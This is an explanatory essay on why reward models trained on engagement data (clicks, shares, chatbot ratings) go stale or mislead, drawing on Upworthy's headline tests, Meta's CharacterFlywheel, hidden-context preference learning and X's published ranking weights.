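| Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on numerical summaries of the headlines | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on each headline's share of the clicks | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click and view counts | 87.4% |

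The gap between the last two rows is within the margin of error. Giving the general models more compute helped only a little. On a sample of 600 pairs, Opus 5.5 reached 73.7% with extended reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts. A much smaller model trained on clicks beat one of the strongest general models, which suggests that the general models lacked information about this audience more than they lacked ability.

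For example, headlines with a question mark tended to lose, but the untrained Qwen3-8B preferred them. Opus 5.5 preferred headlines without one, as readers did, but less than half as strongly.

The trained models did not obviously get worse as the test headlines got newer. The small model's accuracy varied between 80.5% and 87.2% over the seven months of test data, with no steady decline. Jung and An also trained the simple classifier only on tests from before late June 2013 and scored it on headlines from 2015. Its accuracy fell by 3.3 percentage points. Training it on an equally small sample of recent data lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and the difference between the two drops was within the noise.

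The 87% accuracy came from a much easier task than Martin and colleagues' 5%. Both headlines in a pair have the same article, image and publisher, and they are shown to the same mix of visitors, even on a day when a celebrity story has drawn that celebrity's fans to the site. Editors saw the running click counts but visitors did not, so the tests resemble the MusicLab group that chose alone. The model also only has to predict which headline did better. A headline that gets 20% more clicks wins its pair, but that advantage would be hard to notice among posts whose audiences differ a thousandfold in size.

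Jung and An also made the pairs easier by choosing, from each experiment, the two headlines with the most clearly different click rates. They excluded about a third of the test experiments because no pair had a statistically significant difference. The best model picked the best headline from a full set 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of its failures are unavoidable, because the headline with the most clicks may have come first by chance.

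How much the text can predict also depends on which behaviour is being predicted. One test used short videos that a platform had inserted into people's feeds at random. The model predicted from the captions which of two videos a viewer had watched for longer, and even after training on viewing records it was right only 56% of the time. Captions leave out most of a video, so a model given the videos themselves might do better.

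### What luck does to training

A reward model can still be useful when luck affects how well individual posts do, because training needs only the average success of each kind of post. Martin and colleagues mention an earlier Twitter model whose predictions were almost exactly right on average, although it explained only about a third of the variance between individual cascades. The difficulty is collecting enough data to learn those averages.

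Clicks are the easier case, since each view is close to a separate trial. The average click rate in the Upworthy archive is 1.5%. Detecting a 10% relative improvement at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power would take over 100,000 views of each version. The average version in the archive had about 3,600, which is enough to detect an improvement of roughly 60%. Jung and An addressed this by pooling thousands of tests. Their model trained on click shares scored 77.8% with a quarter of the 7,537 training sets, 84.5% with half, and 86.5% with all of them.

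Shares are harder to predict because people respond to each other. The 700 people in a MusicLab world produced a single chart, and if the first few had chosen differently, many of the others might have too. Similarly, a post with a million views is only one cascade, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of posts than to the number of people who saw them.

Training on pairs doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose that content accounts for a fraction $h$ of the variance in success, and that content and luck both follow bell curves. The chance that the better of two random posts does better in the log is

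$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi} \arcsin \sqrt{h}$$

If $h$ is 5%, this comes to 57%, so 43% of the training pairs would have the wrong winner. A reward model can still learn from such data, but it needs far more pairs.

The most successful posts are especially misleading about which content does well. Under the same assumptions, content accounts on average for only a fraction $h$ of a post's lead over the average post. With $h$ at 5%, a post that did very well probably had content only slightly better than average and owed the rest of its lead to luck. A developer who trains a generator on the top posts would mostly be teaching it to imitate posts that got lucky. Walter's scoring rule would reward resemblance to these posts as much as resemblance to posts that succeeded because of their content.

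Waiting for the final count may not help, because early luck can last. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to MusicLab, inverted the popularity ranking and showed the false version to new participants, in an experiment with 12,207 people. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A developer could average out some of this luck by releasing the same post to several separate audiences, as MusicLab did with its songs. Cheng and colleagues found that separate cascades of the same content on Facebook differed greatly in size, but a newly generated post usually has only one cascade.

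## Changes in trends and in the user population

A reward model can go out of date even if it was trained on enough posts to average out luck. People may start to respond differently to the same content, or the people responding may change. In both cases, a log of totals shows only that a kind of post that used to do well no longer does.

To separate the two, divide the audience into groups, such as beginners and experts. Let $p_g$ be group $g$'s share of the people who supply the data, and $v_g$ the fraction of that group who respond well to a given post. The shares together make up the *population mix*. The logged rate is $V = \sum_g p_g v_g$, and its change from an earlier time 0 to a later time 1 is

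$$V_1 - V_0 = \sum_g p_{g,0}\,(v_{g,1} - v_{g,0}) + \sum_g (p_{g,1} - p_{g,0})\,v_{g,1}$$

The first sum is zero if every group responds as it did before, and the second is zero if the mix of groups stays the same. The recommender system can affect both sums, but we assume for now that the system doesn't change.

### How a technique wears out

Upworthy's headline tests show how fast a successful style can fade. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015, and allowed for the date of each. A headline published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of getting a click. Their estimates imply that a typical headline had a click rate of about 1.5% one standard deviation before the average date and 0.8% one standard deviation after it. The two dates are about 15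 months apart if Upworthy ran its tests at an even pace.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers. A headline that promises a surprise is striking at first, but after many such headlines most readers have a fair idea of what they will find.

Imitation can have a similar effect. Other publishers copied Upworthy's methods, and a headline style stands out less as more headlines use it. Readers could therefore tire of the style without ever having visited Upworthy. They can also learn to distrust a technique. In the experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, clickbait often made readers suspect manipulation. Readers who have been disappointed by such headlines several times also have good reason to ignore the next one.

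These explanations lead to different predictions. If the format has lost only its novelty, its click rate should fall back to that of ordinary posts and stay there. If the feed is saturated, the click rate may recover once imitators stop using the format. Distrust could push the click rate below that of ordinary posts, and could also hurt whatever the same publisher tries next. The falling click rate at Upworthy is compatible with all three explanations.

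The decline is clear, but its cause is uncertain, and readers may not have changed at all. The archive holds only totals for each headline, with no data on individuals. Upworthy grew very quickly, so its later visitors may have been less keen than its early ones. Facebook also introduced new algorithmic policies in response to Upworthy's methods.

The decline would mislead a reward model trained to predict click rates directly, because a mediocre headline from early 2013 could have a higher rate than an excellent one from 2015. Training on pairs from the same test avoids this, as long as both headlines ran at the same time. In some of Upworthy's tests they apparently did not. Randomisation is doubtful in 22% of the tests, and the best guess in Matias (2024) is that a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic, was probably the cause. It would have served one version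 of the page to everybody until the copy expired, then the next. The two headlines would then have had different visitors at different times, so a difference in clicks might have come from the time of day.

### Reward models a month later

CharacterFlywheel, a Meta project by Nie and colleagues, provides a rare record of how reward models perform on data collected after their training. In 2024 and 2025, Meta built 15 versions of a language model for social chat, starting from Llama 3.1. People use the chat model to create characters, each with a name, traits and instructions, and to talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. The first seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024. For each version, Meta collected conversations, trained reward models on judgements of the replies, trained a new chat model to score higher on those reward models, and compared it with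 the old one in A/B tests.

Trained annotators, not users, made these judgements. In the static task, annotators read an existing conversation and chose the more engaging of two final replies. In the interactive task, they chatted with a character and compared two replies at each turn. A reward model then had to pick the reply the annotator had preferred, so chance accuracy is 0.5.

Each reward model was trained on all data batches up to its date. The table gives its accuracy on every batch, first for the static task and then for the interactive task.

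| Latest training batch | 23 September 2024 | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.572 / 0.503 | 0.558 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.513 |
| October | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | 0.557 / 0.510 | 0.555 / 0.521 |
| November | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | 0.619 / 0.546 |
| December | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

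On static conversations, the September model scored 0.725 on its own batch and 0.572 on the October batch, dated 25 days later, losing about two thirds of its margin over chance. On interactive chats, its score fell from 0.608 to 0.503, which is roughly chance.

Some of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from disagreement between annotators, not from differences in date. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies. Trained reward models that score one reply at a time were right about 60% of the time when the test used one annotator's label, picked at random, and about 71% of the time on pairs where all three annotators agreed. An accuracy of 0.6 on the interactive task may therefore be better than it looks. But this disagreement affects every batch, so it doesn't explain why accuracy drops so much from one batch to the next.

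The rest of the table doesn't fit well with the idea that people's view of what makes a chatbot engaging changes within a month. If tastes were drifting steadily, the September model should have done worse on each later batch. It scored 0.572, 0.558 and 0.575 on the later static batches, so almost the whole loss came between September's batch and the next one. The December model scored 0.742 on September's static batch, slightly more than the September model itself. If annotators had reversed their preferences between similar replies, a reward model that doesn't take the date as input would struggle to be right about both batches, unless the text revealed the period, for instance through the chatbot's changing habits.

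More probably, the replies changed, since Meta released a new chatbot about once a month after the launch and each batch probably contained replies from different models. Meta also added image generation, at first only when users asked for a picture and later also when the model's output indicated that one would help. Two of the later versions used far more emojis until Meta corrected the problem. The questions for annotators also changed as new faults appeared. Meta sampled conversations partly to match the languages, regions and purposes of its current users, so a change in the user population could also alter a batch.

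The fall from 0.725 to 0.572 therefore shows how quickly a reward model became unreliable for a changing product, rather than the effect of social trends alone. For the developer this may be just as serious as a shift in trends, because a reward model that scores 0.503 on new chats provides almost no guidance for training until it learns from fresh data.

### Testing on later posts

Most studies of reposting split their data at random into training and test sets. The model is then tested on posts from the same hours as its training posts, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would predict reposts a week later. In a *temporal split*, researchers train the model on earlier data and test it only on later data.

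In *The Significance of User Characteristics for Reposting Prediction on X*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared models that used only the text of a post, only facts about the sender and recipient, or both. They collected 63,336 posts, most of them reposts, with 14 popular hashtags from 27 July to 14 August 2022. For each repost, they found five similar posts with the same hashtag, from the same 24 hours, that the person had not reposted. The models had to predict which posts the person had reposted.

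Their measure, the F1 score, combines precision $P$ (the fraction of predicted reposts that were real) with recall $C$ (the fraction of real reposts that the model predicted):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

A perfect model scores 1. Random guessing scores 0.167 here, because one post in six was a repost. The best type of model, based on decision trees, had these average scores:

| Test | Text only | Sender and recipient only | Both |
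|---|---|---|---|
| Random split within a hashtag | 0.742 | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Temporal split within a hashtag | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.815 |
| Hashtag absent from the training data | 0.117 | 0.705 | 0.697 |

Going from a random to a temporal split lowered the text-only model's score by 0.163 and that of the model with user information by only 0.053, even though all the data came from the same 19 days. The smaller training sets in the temporal tests seem to explain little of the drop, because the results hardly changed when Xu and colleagues repeated those tests using all the earlier posts instead of only the most recent ones.

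On a new hashtag, the text-only model did worse than guessing. A model that learns from text depends on the vocabulary, names and subjects in its training data, and much of that is useless for a new topic, so the result doesn't mean that people had reversed their tastes. The same problem may arise within a hashtag when a new event changes what people are discussing.

Xu and colleagues conclude that decisions to repost are largely independent of content, but that seems too strong. The most informative feature by far was whether the recipient followed the sender, and following someone also makes their posts much easier to see. The data record what people reposted but not what they saw, so user information may partly predict who came across a post. The result is still discouraging for using a generator to increase reposts, because the generator controls the text, and the text's predictive value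 faded fastest.

The language of the web changes as well. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate language model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of web text in three large collections. The collections begin in 2013, and the longest runs to 2025. They then tested every model on every year in the same collection. If $L(s,t)$ is the prediction error on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, the cost of the mismatch is

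$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Subtracting $L(t,t)$ corrects for some years being harder to predict than others. The remaining difference grew smoothly with the gap between the years, and it was greater when the model had to predict later text rather than earlier text. One plausible reason is that people in 2023 still wrote about the events of 2015, while nobody in 2015 could write about those of 2023. Developers always face the harder case because they train models on past text and deploy them later.

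This finding, from October 2026, is about text rather than audiences' responses to it, so we can't infer from it how fast tastes change. The sharpest yearly change in the text came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. The text therefore changed partly because it came from different websites, which parallels a change in the mix of users.

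### Whether findings about social media expire

Kevin Munger, who helped create the Upworthy archive, thinks this kind of decay is a problem for social science in general. A finding has *temporal validity* if it still holds when someone later wants to use it. In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), Munger argues that research on online behaviour often lacks temporal validity.

Researchers can apply a result to a new place by estimating the effect separately for different kinds of people and circumstances, then reweighting the estimates to match the new place. This works only if everything relevant in the new place also occurred somewhere in the original data. The same method can fail for the future, which can always contain something relevant that the data did not. For example, researchers who studied government censorship before smartphones spread could not have measured how smartphones would change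 the effects of censorship, even with more data from the same years.

Munger accepts that this hardly matters for subjects that change slowly. But a finding about the internet may be obsolete before other researchers have published a replication. For predictive models, the conclusion is that "old enough data is simply useless for today's prediction".

Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues consider this too pessimistic in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (2024), a reply to a later version of the argument, Munger's *Temporal Validity as Meta-Science* (2023). They point out that every causal conclusion rests on assumptions, even one from a randomised experiment, where researchers usually assume that treating one person doesn't affect another. Having to assume something about the future is therefore not a special defect.

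They also think that a finding can be useful even if it doesn't carry over exactly. Their example is the germ theory of disease. Many diseases aren't caused by microorganisms, but the theory still gives doctors good reason to look for one. Much social change consists of people adapting to incentives, as when creators adjust their posts to a platform's ranking system. Researchers can study how people adapt, even if they can't predict each result.

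The disagreement depends partly on what the knowledge is for. A claim like "Readers tire of a format once everyone copies it" might stay true through many changes of format, which supports Jang and colleagues. But a reward model mostly learns particulars, such as which phrases and formats did well, without separately learning why they worked. Munger's worry therefore seems more applicable to training. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* takes an intermediate position by deriving limits on how much the uncertainty of a causal estimate grows as people apply it further into the future.

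Some effects of wording last even when overall click rates change. In the headline tests, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each extra positive word lowered it by about 1%. Claire Robertson, the study's first author, said in an interview with Dolan (2024), in *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests*, that the effect of negativity was present throughout the period. Negative wording therefore kept an advantage even though the typical click rate fell by nearly half. A reward model trained on pairs from the early tests would still have predicted that advantage correctly in the later ones.

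The faulty tests don't seem to have produced this result. When Matias's team told other researchers about the problem, Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found a similar pattern for sharing. There is also reason to expect the pattern to last, since people pay more attention to negative information from infancy onwards.

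Still, this is a small effect over 27 months on one website, and its size may have changed even though it was present throughout. Jung and An's classifier lost little accuracy between 2013 and 2015, which is also mildly encouraging. Both results come from the easier task of comparing headlines for the same article.

### When the users change

Munger distinguishes two assumptions behind reusing an old result. The first is that each kind of person still responds in the same way, and the second is that the population still has the same mix of people. Offline, that mix usually changes slowly, because it takes time for people to grow up, move and die, but most of an online service's audience can turn over in a year or two.

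Suppose a chatbot can answer in style X, which is short and friendly, or style Y, which is detailed and technical. Its casual and expert users approve of each style at different rates.

| | Approve of X | Approve of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 70% | 50% |
| Experts | 40% | 60% |
| All, if 80% are casual | 64% | 52% |
| All, if 30% are casual | 49% | 57% |

X wins by 12 points when 80% of users are casual and loses by 8 when 30% are. Approval of X has fallen by 15 points even though no user's preferences have changed. A developer who sees only the totals might conclude that users have come to like short answers less. In the formula for the change in $V$, the first sum is zero and the second accounts for the whole change.

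If $c$ is the fraction of casual users, X's lead over Y is $0.4c - 0.2$, so the two styles tie when half the users are casual. If a service's share of casual users fell from 90% to 60%, X's lead would shrink from 16 points to 4, but the service's training data would still favour X. A much smaller fall, from 55% to 45%, would put Y ahead.

The audiences of real chatbots have grown enough for such changes to be possible. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. In September 2026, OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total. Even if all of the first 100 million had stayed, they would have made up less than an eighth of ChatGPT's users by October 2025. People who took up a chatbot in its first year probably want different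 things from it than the next 700 million, but user counts don't measure whether or how their preferences differ.

Training also depends on the mix of people who leave ratings, rather than the mix of all users. Suppose that 80% of users are casual, but an expert is about nine times as likely as a casual user to rate an answer. Casual users then supply about 30% of the ratings. The ratings favour Y by 57% to 49%, although the users as a whole prefer X by 64% to 52%. The company could cause such a change without gaining or losing any users, for example by moving the rating buttons to a menu that few casual users open.

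Some evidence of this kind of selection comes from social media. In the interview with Dolan, Robertson said that only a small subset of users post often, and that in politics these tend to be the most extreme, while many others read without posting. Moderate opinions can therefore become invisible. This evidence concerns political posts, and people who rate chatbots may differ from other users in a different way, or may differ less.

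Paying trained annotators, as Meta did for CharacterFlywheel, gives the developer more control over who supplies the judgements. But the annotators are not the users, so a stable panel could keep approving a style that a changing audience no longer likes.

### What pooled preferences hide

A developer who knew the ratings came from two groups could track each group and reweight them as the mix changed. A standard reward model makes this impossible because it learns a single score for each output from everyone's combined choices.

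Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents. They call anything that affects people's choices, but that the reward model does not take as input, *hidden context*. The identity of the person choosing is one example. They assume unlimited data in which every pair of outputs is equally likely to come up for comparison. Under those conditions, they prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule:

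$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of outputs, and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $a$ to $b$. The Borda count is an output's average chance of winning a comparison. With only two outputs, the one the majority prefers has the higher Borda count.

This rule does not account for how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and value other advice 1 point more than information about the grant, while the remaining 20% value the grant information 10 points more. On average, the grant information is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8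 \times 1 = 1.2$ points more. But other advice wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, by $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$. Training then steers the chatbot away from mentioning the grant.

Optimisation makes a chatbot's behaviour more lopsided than the annotator preferences it is based on. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. The reward model scores direct answers about 0.4 higher, and a chatbot that maximises the reward will give direct answers to everyone. If the mix of annotators changes so that only 45% prefer direct answers, those answers will score 0.2 lower than careful caveats, and the retrained chatbot will add caveats for everyone.

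The date can be hidden context too. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention annotators whose preferences depend on the day of the week or the month. A reward model that doesn't take the date as input combines months the same way it combines people. Suppose readers preferred one format in each of the first five months of a log and another in the sixth, with the same size of majority and the same amount of data each month. The reward model will favour the old format, although the sixth month is probably a better guide to the seventh.

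Looking more closely at the same comparisons may not reveal the groups. Suppose there are three replies, A, B and C, and two audiences. In the first, everybody chooses at random. In the second, half the people prefer A to B and B to C, and the other half have the opposite order. Every pair splits 50–50 in both audiences, so the reward model gives all three replies the same score in both. Yet if the group that prefers A grows to 70% of the second audience, A will beat C in 70% of comparisons there, while the first audience will still split 50–50.

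Full rankings would tell the two apart, because the divided audience produces only two of the six possible orders. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that when annotators differ, no finite number of pairwise choices can identify their hidden types, and the developer needs rankings of three or more replies. Logs of ordinary use rarely contain such rankings, since a user normally sees one reply, or at most two.

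A developer who knows which group each person belongs to can train reward models for specific groups. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's data. This model tends to learn the majority's preferences, so *PAFO* continues training copies of it on each minority group's data. Without group labels, a developer can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. In their test dataset, some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the data didn't record which criterion each had used. The estimated ranges showed where the two criteria conflicted. But a wide range does not identify the cause of the disagreement, which could be two groups of users, two periods with different tastes, or people who judge inconsistently.

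## How recommender systems shape the measured result

A platform can change the measured response to a post by changing who sees what, even if its users and their tastes stay the same. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, the models that order comments on Facebook and the signals they use "change frequently".

The expected number of times people share a post $y$ is

$$s(y) = \sum_u e_u(y)\, a_u(y)$$

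where $e_u(y)$ is the chance that the platform shows the post to user $u$, and $a_u(y)$ is the chance that $u$ shares it after seeing it. The post's expected reach is the sum of the $e_u$ alone. A generator affects $a_u$ directly, since that depends on what the post contains. It affects $e_u$ only through the recommender system's guess at how $u$ will react, and the platform can change what it does with that guess at any time.

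The recommender affects a post's share rate (shares divided by views) as well as its total shares, because it chooses who sees the post. Suppose that 10% of a platform's 1,000 chess fans would share a certain post, and 1% of its other 99,000 users would. If the recommender shows the post only to the fans, it gets 100 shares and a share rate of 10%. If everyone sees it, it gets 1,090 shares and a rate of 1.09%. Showing the same post to everyone therefore raises its score for a developer who trains on total shares and lowers it for one who trains on share rate.

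### How X ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published more about its ranking than most platforms have. The documentation released with its code describes how X assembles the "For You" feed each time a user opens it (X, 2026).

The first step is *retrieval*, which gathers candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. The rest of the platform has too many posts to rank in full, so one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system takes the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by authors the user has blocked or muted. The system scores only the posts that remain, so even a good post can be excluded before scoring.

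Next, a larger network adapted from the language model Grok-1 looks at what the user has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts how the user will respond to each candidate. In the May 2026 version it estimated the probabilities of 15 actions. Most are welcome ones, such as liking, replying, reposting, sharing, or following the author, but the list also includes blocking, muting and reporting. The score is the weighted sum

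$$\text{score}(u, y) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(u, y)$$

where $p_i(u,y)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $i$ on post $y$, and $w_i$ is the weight X gives that action. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

X then adjusts the scores and shows the highest-scoring posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code as of an August 2026 update, describes the adjustments. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, and the third keeps 43.75%. One little-seen post by a small account can move up to around fifteenth place, to give it a chance of being seen. The discount on reposts is especially relevant to virality because it makes it harder for a post to spread from person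 to person.

Scoring cuts a few thousand candidates to 50, and 35 of those reach the user. A small change in score can therefore decide whether one post appears and make no difference to another. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that Twitter's older system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The effect on reach could be smaller or larger than that, depending on the user and the post, and only Twitter could have measured it.

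### What X published and what it held back

Twitter first released its ranking code in March 2023. It withheld the trained models and the data on privacy grounds, and it also withheld most of the code for detecting rule-breaking posts. It did publish the weights. Narayanan explains that Twitter stored these separately from the code because it needed to adjust them often.

According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Twitter weighted a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered at 75. Narayanan's *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* also gives a like a weight of 0.5, but gives a reply only 13.5, or 27 likes. One of the two may have misread the file containing the weights, but Twitter more likely halved the reply weight between the two analyses, since Narayanan notes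 that it updated the file soon after the release.

The January 2026 release covered an entirely new system and omitted more. The omissions included the weights, the training data, the trained model, and any code for advertisements (PPC Land, 2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports that X had left out the weights "for security reasons". An outsider could learn that replies affected the ranking, but not whether they counted more than likes.

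The code was also readable but not runnable, according to Bessi (2026) in *xAI*. The May update changed 187 files and partly fixed this. It added a small pre-trained version of the ranking model, a script that runs retrieval and ranking together, and the code for classifying posts and placing advertisements. The documentation still gave no values for the weights.

X published its ranking weights in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates the change to 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a report that the codebase had become 10 to 15 times larger. A like now had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234.

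The weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received, so people were wrong when they soon concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model predicts a 0.01% chance that a viewer will report a post, the score drops by 0.0234, as much as a 4.7% chance of a like would add. Rare actions need large weights to influence the score.

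The weights have kept changing since. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which Mick tracks each release with the help of an AI model, lists the weight for "not interested" as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. This is one user's reading, so it is weaker evidence than X's own documentation. A single weight can also mislead, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking; only the ratios matter. Mick gives the December weight of a like as 0.708. If it was 0.5 in August, "not interested" went from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like in magnitude, so it became slightly less important relative to a like even though its own weight grew by 29%.

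Other changes don't involve the weights. In July 2026, X began to favour replies from people the user follows when ordering the comments under a post (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). Mick also found a rule, not yet switched on, that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. If X turned it on, a model that had learned to maximise reposts would perform much worse.

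Even if X published its complete code, outsiders couldn't calculate how many people a given post would reach, because they can't check that X runs the code it publishes and they don't have users' histories.

### Two posts and one weight

Two hypothetical posts illustrate how changing a weight affects training data. Post A is a pleasant photograph that many people like and few reply to, and Post B is a provocative question. Suppose a like has a weight of 1.

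| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply has weight 20 | Score if a reply has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Cutting the reply weight from 20 to 5 puts A ahead of B, even though the posts and the audience's feelings about them haven't changed.

After the ranking weight changes, the log will look as if people's preferences had changed. Suppose the higher-ranked post gets 10,000 views and the other gets 1,000. Under the old weight, the provocative question (B) ranks higher and gets 200 likes and 100 replies, while the photograph (A) gets 100 likes and 2 replies. B has twice as many likes, although a viewer is five times as likely to like A. Under the new weight, A ranks higher and gets 1,000 likes and 20 replies, while B gets 20 likes and 10 replies. A reward model trained on pairs from the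 first period, with total likes as the measure, would learn to prefer provocative questions to photographs and would be wrong about every such pair from the second period.

The order of A and B flips at the point where a reply is worth ten likes, which is the ratio in X's August weights. With a like at 0.5 and a reply at 5, both posts score 0.06. But X added 15 to the reply weight when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one. For those viewers, B would score 0.21 and A would score 0.09. The same two posts can therefore rank differently on the same day for an author's mutual followers and for strangers.

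The model can predict replies without any information about why people reply. An angry reply still counts as a reply, which may partly explain the finding in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. X may be trying to correct for some of this. According to Mick, it now labels posts that fish for replies and is supposed to ignore the predicted replies to those posts. Mick could not confirm that the setting for ignoring them was on. If it was, B would fall to 0.02 under either weight.

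### Giving popularity itself a weight

X's published formula has no term for how popular a post already is, although popularity can enter through the predictions. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, Davidson and Ye (2025) give popularity its own weight and vary that weight to see when one item takes over.

Their simulation has 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1, and in the main test 11 items with evenly spaced stances on the same scale. At each of 1,000 steps the recommender shows every user one item. The user may like it, dislike it or do neither, watches some fraction of it, and shifts opinion a little towards it. The recommender then recalculates a value for each user $i$ and item $j$:

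$$P_{ij} = (1-\omega)\,\frac{A_{ij} + B_{ij}}{2} + \omega\, C_j$$

$A_{ij}$ is how often the user has liked the item when it was shown, $B_{ij}$ rises with how much of it the user watched, and $C_j$ is the item's share of all likes over the last five steps. The weight $\omega$ runs from 0, where only the user's own behaviour counts, to 1, where only popularity does. The chance of showing an item is proportional to $e^{7P_{ij}}$, so items with a higher $P_{ij}$ are shown more often, but not always.

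Davidson and Ye ran each setting 50 times. When $\omega$ was below 0.5, no item dominated, except when the recommender's memory covered only the latest step and it kept recommending whichever item led at the start. Above 0.5, a single item typically took a large share of all likes. The longer the recommender's memory, the higher $\omega$ had to be for this to happen.

We can roughly estimate the threshold by ignoring personal taste. If one item has received all the recent likes, the chance that it is shown next is $e^{7\omega}/(e^{7\omega} + 10)$. This is 45% when the weight $\omega$ is 0.3, 77% when it is 0.5 and 99.1% when it is 1. The item's lead therefore soon disappears when the weight is low but becomes self-sustaining when it is high.

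Content still affected which item went viral, usually one with a neutral stance, close to the opinions of many users. But whether any item went viral depended mostly on the recommender. Chance also played a part. In another set of runs, with 21 items and $\omega$ at 0.5, an item went viral in some simulations but not in others with identical settings. In one simulation, it took off only around step 800.

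The 0.5 threshold is specific to this model and isn't an estimate for any real platform. Each "item" stands for all content with a given stance, so a viral item is closer to a viral opinion than to a viral post. Davidson and Ye also point out that their recommender pools everyone's likes, so only one item can go viral at a time, whereas on real platforms different items can go viral in different communities.

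### Upworthy and the Facebook feed

Upworthy is the best-known case of a publisher that optimised its content by experiment and then lost its distribution. Its stories spread mainly through Facebook, and its audience reportedly peaked at about 85 million people a month. In November 2013 Facebook changed how its feed ranked posts, and Upworthy's traffic collapsed.

Upworthy's headline tests were good at finding the better headline, but they could not have predicted the collapse, because they measured $a_u$ and the collapse was in $e_u$. The tests compared headlines for the same story among people who were already looking at one of them. Suppose one headline gets clicks from 2% of viewers and another from 1.5%. With a million views each, they earn 20,000 and 15,000 clicks. If a change in the feed cuts the views to 400,000 each, they earn 8,000 and 6,000. The first headline still wins the test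 by the same margin, but the publisher has lost 60% of its clicks.

Reader fatigue and imitation probably contributed to Upworthy's decline, even though its timing fits a change in Facebook's ranking. Such a change can cut a publisher's traffic within days, while readers usually tire of a style more slowly. But imitators were copying Upworthy's headlines at the time, and the click rate in its own tests fell by nearly half over a little more than a year. A feed change reduces the number of people who arrive and can alter what kind of people they are, but it does not directly make them less willing to click.

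These explanations also overlap. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement will demote a style once people stop responding to it, even if no engineer changes the code. Facebook's new policies were also partly a response to the methods that Upworthy had made popular. Upworthy had no comparison group of readers who kept the old feed, so nobody can say how much traffic it would have lost without the change. The archive of its tests is little help because their randomisation was faulty from June 2013 to January 2014, which includes the month of the change.

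### A published experiment on a changing feed

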